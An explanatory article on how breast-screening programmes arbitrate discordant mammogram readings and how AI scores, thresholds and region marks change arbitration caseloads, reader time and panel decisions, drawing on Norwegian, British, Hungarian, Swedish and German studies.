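# How AI input changes arbitration and consensus decisions in breast screening

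## How two readings become one recall decision

Breast screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. Readers examine these X-rays, called mammograms, for signs of cancer. In most countries the readers are radiologists, and in Britain they also include specially trained radiographers. A reader judges whether a woman should be recalled, meaning called back for further tests, but does not diagnose cancer. Few of the women screened have cancer. In Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women who attend.

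In the United States, one person usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people each judge the same mammogram, and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest this over single reading. Two readers find more cancers than one, but they sometimes disagree about whether to recall a woman. Arbitration turns differing or positive readings into one recall decision.

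### One mammogram, from reading to decision

In Norwegian breast screening, a radiographer takes two views of each breast. Two radiologists read the images independently, and each gives each breast a score of 1 for negative, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant or 5 for high suspicion of malignancy. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report a median of 25 seconds per reading in 2024.

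If both radiologists give a 1, the screen is negative and needs no further review. A score of 2 or higher from either radiologist flags the examination as suspicious. If the first radiologist gives the left breast a 2 and the second gives it a 1, for example, the examination is a discordant case and goes to a consensus meeting, where at least two radiologists look at it together. If they cannot agree, they ask a third. The discussion takes about two minutes on average.

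The meeting can recall the woman, which takes about an hour of a radiologist's time and causes the woman some anxious days. It can instead dismiss the case, overruling the radiologist who flagged it. A dismissed examination counts as a negative screen. Norway has no standard short-term follow-up (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*), so the woman waits two years for her next invitation, like a woman whose mammogram nobody flagged.

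### Who arbitrates, and which cases they see

Some programmes give a case to a third reader, who decides alone, and others give it to a group that discusses it. Both arrangements are common even within one country. In a trial at 46 English screening centres between 2012 and 2014, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). One Dutch study used a mixed procedure in which the two readers first discussed their disagreements, resolving 45% of them, and a panel decided the rest.

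A third reader may see both earlier assessments before deciding. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice in Scotland.

*Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) covered 26 studies and found no evidence that a group misses fewer cancers than one person, although some British centres chose groups partly because they expected this. Third readers recalled between 27% and 50% of the cases they saw, and groups recalled between 31% and 66%. The ranges overlap so much, and the programmes behind them differ so much, that they don't show which method is better. Few of the studies followed the dismissed women long enough to count the cancers that appeared later. The review also describes how group decisions can go wrong when a dominant member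 sways the others or when people say what they think the rest want to hear. One research team avoided discussion and took the majority of independent readings, so that no reader could talk another out of a finding.

Programmes also differ in which cases go to arbitration, and this affects the statistics a good deal. Under one rule, only disagreements go, so if both readers want recall, the woman is recalled without a panel looking at her images. Under the other rule, which Norway follows, every examination flagged by one or both readers goes to the panel. Some of the English centres also arbitrated agreed recalls to bring their recall rates down.

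The disagreements-only rule is weaker when the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared 382,490 English women whose second reader could not see that decision with 736,701 whose second reader could. When the first reader wanted recall, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. Some second readers who can see the first decision seem to agree to recalls they would not have chosen themselves, so those cases skip arbitration. Final recall was slightly lower with blinding (3.96% against 4.16%), and cancer detection was about the same. Part of the difference may come from the centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where blinding was in use, and blinding the second reader cannot have influenced the first readers' decisions.

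Experience also plays a part. In 83,265 Scottish examinations, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more years of experience than they did. Agreement varied widely from pair to pair. They estimated that a pair with high agreement (0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect) would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to a third reader for arbitration than a pair with low agreement (0.4). The number of cases that reach a panel therefore depends on the readers and on what they can see of each other's work, as well as on the mammograms.

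### The measures, on 10,000 invented women

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 women and sends every flagged examination to a panel. Both readers pass 9,300 examinations as normal, one reader alone flags 500, and both readers flag the remaining 200. The panel therefore discusses 700 cases. It recalls 280 women, 130 of the 500 flagged by one reader and 150 of the 200 flagged by both, and dismisses the other 420.

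Of the 280 recalled women, 56 prove to have cancer. Another 14 women have interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The panel had dismissed two of these women, and nobody had flagged the other 12. That makes 70 women with cancer and 9,930 without.

| Measure | What it is | In the invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Women recalled, out of all women screened | 280 of 10,000 = 2.8% |
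| Arbitration rate | Examinations sent to arbitration, out of all examinations | 700 of 10,000 = 7% |
| Consensus recall proportion | Examinations recalled, out of those discussed at arbitration | 280 of 700 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | Women with cancer, out of those recalled | 56 of 280 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | Cancers that screening found, out of all cancers | 56 of 70 = 80% |
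| Specificity | Women not recalled, out of all women without cancer | 9,706 of 9,930 = 97.7% |

A panel that sees only flagged cases can remove women from the recall list but cannot add any. If this programme had no panel and recalled everyone with a flag, it would recall 700 women and find 58 cancers. With the panel, it recalls 280 and finds 56. The panel therefore spares 420 women a recall but misses two cancers that a reader had flagged. It cannot find the 12 cancers that nobody flagged, because it never sees those cases.

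If the readers and panel stay the same but only disagreements go to arbitration, all 200 women whom both readers flagged are recalled automatically. The panel sees 500 cases and recalls 130. The arbitration rate drops to 5% and the consensus recall proportion falls from 40% to 26%, although the panel is no stricter. The recall rate rises to 3.3%, and if none of the 50 extra women recalled has cancer, PPV falls to 17%. Comparing panels in two countries by the share of cases they recall therefore requires knowing which cases each country sends to arbitration.

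Sensitivity also depends on which cancers a study counts. Backmann and colleagues used 2.9 million Norwegian readings to calculate a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 95.6% for single radiologists. They excluded interval cancers, so a cancer that both radiologists missed did not count as a miss for either. Including those cancers would lower the sensitivity.

### What the step does in practice

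Adding a second reader without arbitration raises recall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in a southern region of the Netherlands, adding a second reader increased detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Arbitration can more than undo that rise. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted recall for 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled, fewer than with the first reader alone. About 17,000 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall were therefore not recalled. Only the second reader had picked up 627 of the 7,055 cancers (8.9%). Those cancers were smaller and of lower grade on average, and a larger share were ductal carcinoma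 in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some might never have harmed the woman, so it is hard to say how much the extra detection is worth.

Discordant cases can yield few cancers, as results from two British units show. In Coventry, a third reader arbitrated 5,635 cases over two screening rounds (Garnett, 2011, *Arbitration cancers*). Of these, 27% ended in recall, and 128 women had cancer, about 8% of those recalled. In a Northern Irish unit that held consensus meetings, 312 of 815 discordant cases (38%) led to recall, and 40 women had cancer, about 13% of those recalled (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

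Norway has the most detailed records. Over the programme's first 20 years, about 7% of examinations went to a consensus meeting and 3.2% ended in recall because of something on the mammogram, so the meetings dismissed more than half of the examinations they discussed. The proportions were almost the same in 2024, at 7.2% and 3.2%. Local practice varies much more than the national average does. In 2025, 1.1% of attending women in Telemark had follow-up assessments, compared with 4.1% in Oslo, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Key figures and reports in BreastScreen Norway*. Detection also differed, at 4.0 cancers per 1,000 in Telemark and 7.8 in Oslo, so differences between the women may account for some of the gap.

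In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. Screening found 3,024 cancers, including 697 (23%) that only one of the two radiologists had flagged. For those women, diagnosis at screening depended on the decision to recall them at the consensus meeting.

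It often did not side with that radiologist, and usually it was right. Their counts allow a breakdown by how the case arrived:

| | One radiologist flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed at consensus | 35,818 | 14,204 |
| Recalled | 8,810 (25%) | 10,970 (77%) |
| Cancer found after recall | 697 (8% of recalled) | 2,327 (21% of recalled) |
| Dismissed | 27,008 | 3,234 |
| Interval cancer after dismissal | 97 | 20 |

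Under the disagreements-only selection rule, all 14,204 women in the right-hand column would have been recalled. After the Norwegian meetings, 3,234 of them were not recalled, and 20 of these had an interval cancer within two years.

Women whom the meeting dismissed had a higher risk of later cancer than women with two negative readings. About 3.9 per 1,000 had an interval cancer, against 1.7 per 1,000 of the women with two negative readings. After adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screen, the odds were 2.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9). The odds of next-round cancer, a cancer found at the following screening round, were 2.8 times as high. The interval cancers after dismissal were fairly advanced. The invasive ones had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. The corresponding figures were 11 mm and 16% for cancers that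 one radiologist had flagged and the meeting had recalled.

It is less clear how much of this results from decisions at the consensus meeting. A woman with an unusual mammogram may be at higher risk whatever is decided about it. Women in the same study who were recalled and fully assessed without a cancer diagnosis still had 1.8 times the odds of an interval cancer, which supports this explanation. The study also analysed results by woman, not by breast, so a later cancer may not have been at the spot the radiologist flagged. Of the 911 interval cancers, 735 followed two negative readings, which did not go to a consensus meeting. Better arbitration could have helped some of the 117 women whose cancers followed a dismissal, but probably not all of them.

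### Where AI comes in

An AI system for mammography analyses the same images as the readers and produces an AI score, a number indicating how suspicious the examination or a region of it is. Some systems use a scale from 1 to 10, others from 0 to 100. Someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which an examination is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Many systems also draw a region mark, a box or outline around the area that raised the score.

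AIMS Norway, a randomised trial that began in November 2024 with a target of 150,000 women, uses all of these. According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, a copy of the trial's registration, the AI system Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 7, and two read the rest. Any examination scoring above 9.8 goes to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist flagged it. The radiologists see the scores and region marks only at that meeting, and they make the recall decision.

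AI can enter arbitration in three ways. It can act as a reader, in which case its flag counts as one of the readings and people must settle any disagreement between it and a human reader. It can provide information to the panel, whose members see its score and region marks when they decide. It can also act as the arbitrator, in which case its output decides the case when two human readers disagree. A programme can combine these roles. In AIMS Norway, a high AI score sends a case to the panel, which then sees that score.

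Backing for the three uses differs. The European Commission's guidelines suggest using AI to support double reading, based on evidence of very low certainty, and advise against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. Hovda and colleagues think AI support in consensus discussions may help keep false alarms down, but they doubt it will remove the need for human arbitration or save much of the time arbitration takes.

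## How an AI reader changes the cases sent to arbitration

When an AI system replaces one of the two human readers, more cases go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of this increase at two London centres of the NHS, Britain's public health service. The paper's NHS AIMS reader study used mammograms from past screening rounds and the readers' original decisions. The human arm kept both readers' decisions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the output of Google's mammography system. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, then applied each centre's usual arbitration rule to both arms.

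| | Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements only) | Centre 2 (arbitrates every flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Human readings, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Human readings, AI arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Extra arbitrations | 1,267 (+142%) | 567 (+22%) |

AI halved the number of human readings at both centres. The panel's caseload more than doubled at centre 1 and grew by about a fifth at centre 2. These counts depend only on what the readers and the AI system flagged, so calculating them doesn't require guessing how a panel would decide. But they rest on the assumption that first readers would flag the same examinations if they knew that AI was reading second, which can't be tested with past decisions.

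### Why a human and an AI system disagree more often

Two readers can make the same number of mistakes and still disagree often if they make different ones. *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a Californian study of 3,183 screening examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The AI system Transpara raised false alarms in 9.7% of examinations and radiologists in 9.5%. Only 71 (13%) of the 541 examinations with a false alarm had one from both. Benign calcifications, which are harmless calcium deposits, made up 40% of what only the AI system flagged, and harmless changes after surgery another 12%. False alarms raised only by radiologists were most often masses (47%). Women with an AI-only false alarm were 60 years old on average and 37% had had a previous breast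 procedure, compared with 52 years and 11% for women with a radiologist-only false alarm.

That study had no second radiologist to compare with the AI system, but the London data allow that comparison. The accuracy figures that Warren and colleagues give for the stage before arbitration imply that at least one of the two human readers at centre 1 flagged about 1,640 examinations, and both flagged about 750 of these (46%). The first reader or the AI system flagged about 2,520, and both flagged about 360 of these (14%). In Norway, two radiologists reading independently both flag 28% of the examinations that either flags, by the counts in the previous section. The Norwegian figure is only a rough guide because the scoring there counts even a "probably benign" finding as a flag, but it suggests that the gap at centre 1 reflects high agreement between the two humans as well as low agreement between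 the human and the AI system.

A small French experiment found a similar pattern. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed examinations from 220 women after either another radiologist or an AI system had marked them. The second reader agreed with the first in 93% of readings when the first was a radiologist and 80% when it was AI. Some of that gap comes from the AI system's extra false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which gave it a specificity of 71.5% on its own, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

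Missing information also causes disagreements. The Google system analyses four current images but no earlier ones, whereas a human reader can look at the woman's previous mammogram and pass a suspicious-looking area that hasn't changed in three years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same system on 115,973 women at five NHS services. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier screening images, first readers flagged 11.8% and the AI system 7.1%. The rates for all women, 5.5% and 6.5%, imply that first readers flagged only about 4.5% of women who had attended before, while the AI system flagged about 6.4%. First-time attenders are also younger on average, so earlier images may not account for all of the drop in the first readers' rate.

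*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how radiologists use earlier images. This Aberdeen study, GEMINI, used another AI system, Mia, as an extra check after ordinary double reading. Mia flagged 1,345 examinations that the human readers had passed. Senior readers reviewed these and dismissed 1,290. Their reason was no notable change from earlier images in 53.6% of the dismissals, benign features in 30.2%, and calcium in blood vessels in 7.0%. Software that could use earlier images might therefore send panels many fewer cases, but the dismissals alone don't show how many real cancers it would also stop flagging.

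Kelly and colleagues report that second readers at both London centres could also see the first reader's opinion, whereas the AI system worked from the images alone. That difference probably explains little of the increase. In a large English comparison of blinded and unblinded reading, Cooper and colleagues found that the two readers disagreed on 3.57% of all examinations with blinding and 3.37% without. This gap of 0.2 percentage points is much smaller than the 5.5-point rise in the arbitration rate at centre 1.

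### Why the arbitration rule matters

The invented programme of 10,000 women illustrates why the same AI system can burden one centre much more than another. If each of its two human readers flags 450 examinations and they agree on 200, then 500 examinations have exactly one flag and 700 have at least one. If an AI system replaces the second reader and also flags 450, but agrees with the first reader on only 100, the number with exactly one flag rises by 40%, to 700, and the number with at least one rises by 14%, to 800.

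No reader in this example flags more examinations than before. Each lost agreement replaces one examination that had two flags with two examinations that have one flag each. This adds two cases for a panel that reviews only disagreements, but only one for a panel that reviews every flagged examination, which already had a larger caseload and would have seen one of the two anyway.

Both effects appear at centre 1. About 880 of its 1,267 extra arbitrations reflect a rise in examinations with any flag. The other 390 or so reflect a fall in agreed recalls, from about 750 to about 360. Under the centre's rule, those women would have gone straight to further tests, but with AI as the second reader, a panel looks at their images first. Using an AI reader therefore moves a centre that arbitrates only disagreements some way towards arbitrating every flagged examination, even though its rule is unchanged.

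If centre 1 had sent every flag to arbitration, its caseload would have risen from about 1,640 to about 2,520, or 53%. That is well below 142% but more than double the 22% at centre 2. The remaining difference comes from the human readers. At centre 2, 11.3% of examinations were flagged by at least one human reader, against about 7.1% at centre 1. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the arbitration practices, presumably because readers flag more freely when they know a panel will check every flag. The AI system performed much the same at both centres, but at centre 2 it replaced a reader who already flagged a lot, so the total rose less.

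Services with the same arbitration rule can still differ in how often their readers flag examinations. Two of the five services in the companion study arbitrated every recall, and their arbitration rates before AI were 12.1% and 5.6%. The three that arbitrated only disagreements had rates between 2.7% and 3.9%. To predict its own increase in arbitration, a service needs its readers' flags and the AI system's output on the same examinations, because another service's percentage could be badly off even under the same rule.

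### How much reader time AI saves

An arbitration takes longer than a reading, so the extra cases use up part of the time that AI saves. Warren and colleagues count one arbitration as five readings. The number comes from an older British study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading 25. Reader time, measured in readings, is then the number of readings plus five times the number of arbitrations:

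| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human arm | 46,038 + 5 × 891 = 50,493 | 45,166 + 5 × 2,558 = 57,956 |
| AI arm | 23,019 + 5 × 2,158 = 33,809 | 22,583 + 5 × 3,125 = 38,208 |
| Saved | 16,684 (33%) | 19,748 (34%) |

The study reports savings of 36% and 44%, and Google's summary by Xi and Golden (2026), *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, repeats them. Dividing the time saved by the human arm's readings alone (46,038 and 45,166), without its arbitrations, gives both percentages. Because the saving is a share of all reader time, the total should include arbitrations, and 33% and 34% are the better figures. Leaving arbitrations out matters most at centre 2, where they take up 22% of reader time even without AI. It also makes AI appear to save a much larger share of reader time at centre 2 than at the other centre, although the shares are almost equal.

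The table leaves out examinations that the AI system could not handle. Of the 50,000 women in the original sample, 4,354 (8.7%) had breast implants, more or fewer than the standard four images, or images of too poor a quality. Two people would still have to read each of these examinations, which adds 8,708 readings to both arms. This lowers the reduction in readings from 50% to 46%, and the reduction in reader time across the two centres from 34% to about 31%. Kelly and colleagues did the same calculation for five services, including both arbitrations and unreadable examinations, and found that reading equivalents fell from 288,616 to 195,983, or 32%.

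The share of examinations an AI system cannot read depends on the product and the local images. Mia excluded 10.4% of examinations in Aberdeen, while an earlier version could not read about 2% at four Hungarian sites.

The factor of five is much less certain than the counts. In Aberdeen, readings took 30 to 60 seconds on average and ordinary arbitrations 60 to 120, so an arbitration took about as long as two readings. Reviews of AI-only flags there were faster, with 63% finished within 30 seconds and about 90% within a minute. But two or three people took part in each of those reviews, so the staff time was two or three times the recorded time. By the Norwegian timings given earlier, an arbitration by two radiologists takes about as much staff time as ten readings.

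If each arbitration takes as much reader time as two readings, AI would save about 43% of reader time at both London centres. If it takes as much as ten, AI would save 19% at centre 1 and 24% at centre 2. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as much reader time as 18 readings at centre 1, or 40 at centre 2. So AI very probably saves reader time at both centres, but a planner who needs to know whether it saves a fifth or two-fifths would need to time the local panel first.

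AI also shifts reader time towards arbitration. Counting each arbitration as five readings, arbitration grows from 9% to 32% of reader time at centre 1 and from 22% to 41% at centre 2. In some British services, radiographers can read mammograms but not arbitrate. AI could free their time there while giving more work to radiologists, the staff the NHS is shortest of. Xi and Golden list the larger arbitration volume among the operational problems still to solve.

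### Using the threshold to control the load

A service can cut the panel's caseload by raising the AI system's operating threshold, which removes some flags without adding any. Google had chosen a separate threshold for each London centre, based on 10,000 earlier examinations from that centre and using rules that balanced sensitivity, specificity and the arbitration rate.

A threshold that works on old images may not work on new ones. In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI system on 9,266 new examinations at two London screening services without showing the results to the readers. They began with thresholds based on images from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of examinations at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

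The team then raised both thresholds. It wanted the AI system to flag at most two percentage points more than the first reader, and the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers. Neither limit is very strict. The increase at centre 1 in the reader study, to 2.4 times the human rate, would have met the second.

| | AI flags before | First reader before | AI flags after | First reader after |
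|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Service 1 reached the two-point target, but Service 2 missed it, with the AI system's rate still 5.3 points above the first reader's. Rates also varied a lot from week to week, so it is hard to tell a real shift from chance over a few weeks.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes for the original mismatch, including human readers who had become more selective since 2016 and a different mix of women. New X-ray machines probably contributed too. In the older data, the AI system flagged 10.9% of examinations from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% from its predecessor. A hospital that replaces its mammography machines could therefore overload its panel without changing the AI software. The mismatch was milder in Aberdeen, where Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0%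 in earlier data from the same site. The study had no time for the recalibration that the vendor recommended.

The London team recalibrated the thresholds using the share of examinations flagged, because interval and next-round cancers take up to three years to appear. The team could see at once how much panel work a stricter setting removed, but not how many of those later cancers it would no longer flag.

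*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier rollout in Hungary, where four screening sites added the AI system Mia to double reading in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists read every examination as before. If they decided against recall but Mia flagged the examination, another radiologist reviewed it. In two overlapping pilots, 10.6% and 11.2% of examinations had this extra review. In the larger pilot, total arbitration rose from 3.0% to 14.2%.

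The sites could not keep that up, so they chose a stricter threshold before daily use began in July 2022. Extra reviews fell to 7.4%, and total arbitration was 10.8%, against 3.3% for double reading alone. Because a stricter threshold only removes flags, the researchers could also work out what an even stricter one would have done to the same examinations:

| | Extra reviews, threshold in use | Extra cancers found | Extra reviews, stricter threshold | Extra cancers still found |
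|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pilot (9,112 examinations) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 13 | 274 (3.0%) | 11 |
| Daily use (15,953 examinations) | 1,186 (7.4%) | 11 | 457 (2.9%) | 10 |

Across the two periods, the stricter setting would have removed two-thirds of the extra reviews while still detecting 21 of the 24 extra cancers. The number of extra reviews per extra cancer detected would have dropped from about 92 to 35. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold in Aberdeen would also have cut the extra reviews, from 1,345 to 896, while still detecting 10 of 11 cancers.

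These numbers are small and include only cancers that a reviewer chose to recall. They leave out any cancer that the AI system flagged and the reviewer dismissed, and the Hungarian follow-up of two to nine months was too short to find most of these. A stricter threshold could therefore miss more than three cancers in 24, if reviewers could learn to recognise more of the cancers that the AI system flags.

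## What changes when a consensus meeting sees AI scores and marks

A panel can decide a case from the mammograms and the readers' opinions alone, or it can also look at the AI output. A programme that shows the output has to choose what to display, whether the panel sees it before or after forming its own view, and whether the readers also see it at first reading. These choices affect how much the panel relies on AI. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. A panel can also rely on AI too little, for example by dismissing a correct flag because no member can see what caused it.

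### What to show, and when

An AI score alone gives a level of suspicion but no reason for it. Suppose an examination scores 9.9 out of 10 and neither reader saw anything. The panel can search the images for whatever raised the score, but if it finds nothing, it must either recall the woman without knowing what to investigate or ignore the score. A low score, which covers the whole examination, may make a reader's well-founded worry about one spot look like a mistake.

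Panels can check region marks against the image. If a mark surrounds a harmless calcified blood vessel, an experienced radiologist can see that and dismiss it. But marks also draw attention away from the rest of the image, and a panel may treat an unmarked area as cleared when its score only fell below a cut-off. This cut-off is a setting that varies between studies. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that the Swedish MASAI trial limited marks to examinations with scores of 8 to 10, to avoid disturbing readers or causing false alarms. A different system, used in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), drew marks from a score of 10 out of 100 but flagged examinations only from 40, so a panel could see marks on an examination that the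 system had not flagged.

Showing AI output only after the panel has formed a view protects the panel's own judgement, at least at first. At first reading, the German system Vara holds back its alert until the radiologist has called an examination unsuspicious, then shows the suspicious region and prompts a second look. But people who have just argued for a decision may defend it and give too little weight to a correct alert. The order is also harder to control at a consensus meeting, because the panel can guess that AI sent any case no reader flagged, even when the AI output is hidden.

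Whether the readers saw the AI output before the meeting also matters. If a radiologist flags an area because AI marked it, and the panel then sees both the flag and a high AI score, it may count one opinion twice. Hiding the output until the meeting keeps the opinions separate. But then AI can't help a reader notice a cancer at first reading, and a cancer that no reader flags reaches the panel only if a high AI score is enough for referral.

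### How radiologists respond to wrong AI output

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, radiologists drift towards the AI system's balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so one kind of error goes up while the other goes down. In the second, they make more errors of both kinds because they trust wrong suggestions. The first could be useful if the people running a programme prefer the AI system's balance. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also cite two earlier mammography experiments, one in which readers followed wrong AI information in 20% to 45% of cases and another in which wrong AI information led radiologists to miss 16% of cancers.

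In one experiment with a consensus step, three radiologists read old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of the three read each examination, and if either flagged it, two of them discussed it. Six weeks later they repeated everything with AI scores and marks visible throughout. They had no earlier images for comparison in either session.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
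| Flagged by at least one reader | 444 (59%) | 352 (46%) |
| Recalled after consensus | 431 (57%) | 337 (44%) |
| Dismissed at consensus | 13 (11 with cancer) | 15 (11 with cancer) |
| Sensitivity after consensus | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity after consensus | 67% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists raised far fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. Their results moved towards the AI system's own sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%, which fits the first kind of bias.

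Almost none of the change came from the consensus step, though. Recalls fell by 94, but the number of flagged examinations had already fallen by 92 before the panel discussed any. The panel dismissed 3% of flagged examinations without AI and 4% with it, whereas Norwegian consensus meetings dismiss more than half. Because so many of the flagged examinations were cancer cases, the panel had little reason to dismiss any, and most of those it did dismiss were cancer cases. The experiment therefore shows how AI can change first readings but provides very little evidence of how it affects a panel's decisions.

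The individual readings do suggest which cases should concern a panel. Between the two sessions, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added only six. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions, so AI probably caused most of the withdrawals, although the AI session always came second. In 57 of the 168 withdrawals (34%), the woman had cancer. The readers withdrew 30% and 48% of the flags they had given a suspicion score of 3 out of 5, but only 6 of the 81 they had scored 4. They withdrew flags for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, more readily than flags for calcifications. AI output swayed these readers most on doubtful findings, which take up much of the time in consensus meetings.

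One possible remedy is to show how reliable the AI output is for each case. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on an experiment with a system that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to use their own judgement on the uncertain ones. Readers' sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73% with ordinary AI output and 62% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. A panel could use such a warning, but the experiment tested the reading of mammograms, not group decisions, and one of the researchers, Manisha Bahl, said larger studies are needed.

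### When readers have already seen the AI output

In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with AI risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. By design, readers knew the score from the start, and they looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists search harder in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

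Readers in MASAI could choose to refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. They referred 1,584 of 39,996 women (4.0%) in the AI group and 1,576 of 40,024 (3.9%) in the control group. The researchers had feared an increase, both because AI marks might need discussion and because radiologists reading alone might feel less sure. AI cut the other readings by almost half, so consensus meetings rose from 3.8% to 6.8% of all readings, with each meeting counted as two readings, as in the trial.

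Lång and colleagues don't report how many of the discussed women the meetings recalled, or whether the meetings looked at AI output. They give recalls only for the whole process, where the AI group had 44 more recalls than the control group (861 vs 817) and 41 more cancers (244 vs 203). The trial told readers to recall women whose AI scores were in the top 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189 of the 490 women with such scores, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

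The final results suggest that the 301 others did not include many missed cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, a 12% reduction. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can see AI output at first reading without a large rise in interval cancers. It can't show whether AI improved or worsened any consensus decision.

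The German PRAIM study does give figures for cases in which AI and a reader disagreed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read in Vara's viewer with 201,079 women whose readers both used other software. Vara tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. If either reader flagged an examination, tagged or not, it went to a consensus conference. Subtracting the tagged examinations from the totals gives the figures for the rest:

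| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Tagged normal** | | |
| Discussed | 8,032 | 5,454 |
| Recalled | 1,905 (23.7%) | 1,162 (21.3%) |
| Cancers | 20 (1.0% of recalled) | 25 (2.2% of recalled) |
| **Not tagged normal** | | |
| Discussed | 24,309 | 16,542 |
| Recalled | 9,698 (39.9%) | 6,565 (39.7%) |
| Cancers | 1,659 (17.1% of recalled) | 1,177 (17.9% of recalled) |

Panels do not seem to have used the "normal" tag as a reason to dismiss cases, since the recall proportion for tagged examinations was slightly higher in the AI group than in the control group. The tag did not make readers flag fewer examinations either, since about 5% of tagged examinations went to a conference in both groups. Per 1,000 tagged examinations discussed, the conferences found 2.5 cancers in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group, but with only 45 cancers in all, this difference may be due to chance.

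It isn't clear who saw the tag, so we can't conclude that panels ignored it. The software displayed AI output only to radiologists using its viewer, and Eisemann and colleagues don't say what was on the screen at the conference. Both original readers and a head radiologist took part, so in the AI group at least one person present had used the AI viewer. In 59% of that group's examinations, only one of the two readers had used it. The control group was not fully shielded from AI, because some radiologists saw the tags in their worklist, read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly because the conference could easily display everyone's annotations only if all the readers had used the same viewer.

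If panels had dismissed every tagged examination, they would have avoided 3,067 recalls across both groups (16% of the total) and missed 45 cancers (1.6% of those found). They would have avoided about 68 recalls for each cancer missed. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but the women with those cancers would have received a negative result after a radiologist had noticed something.

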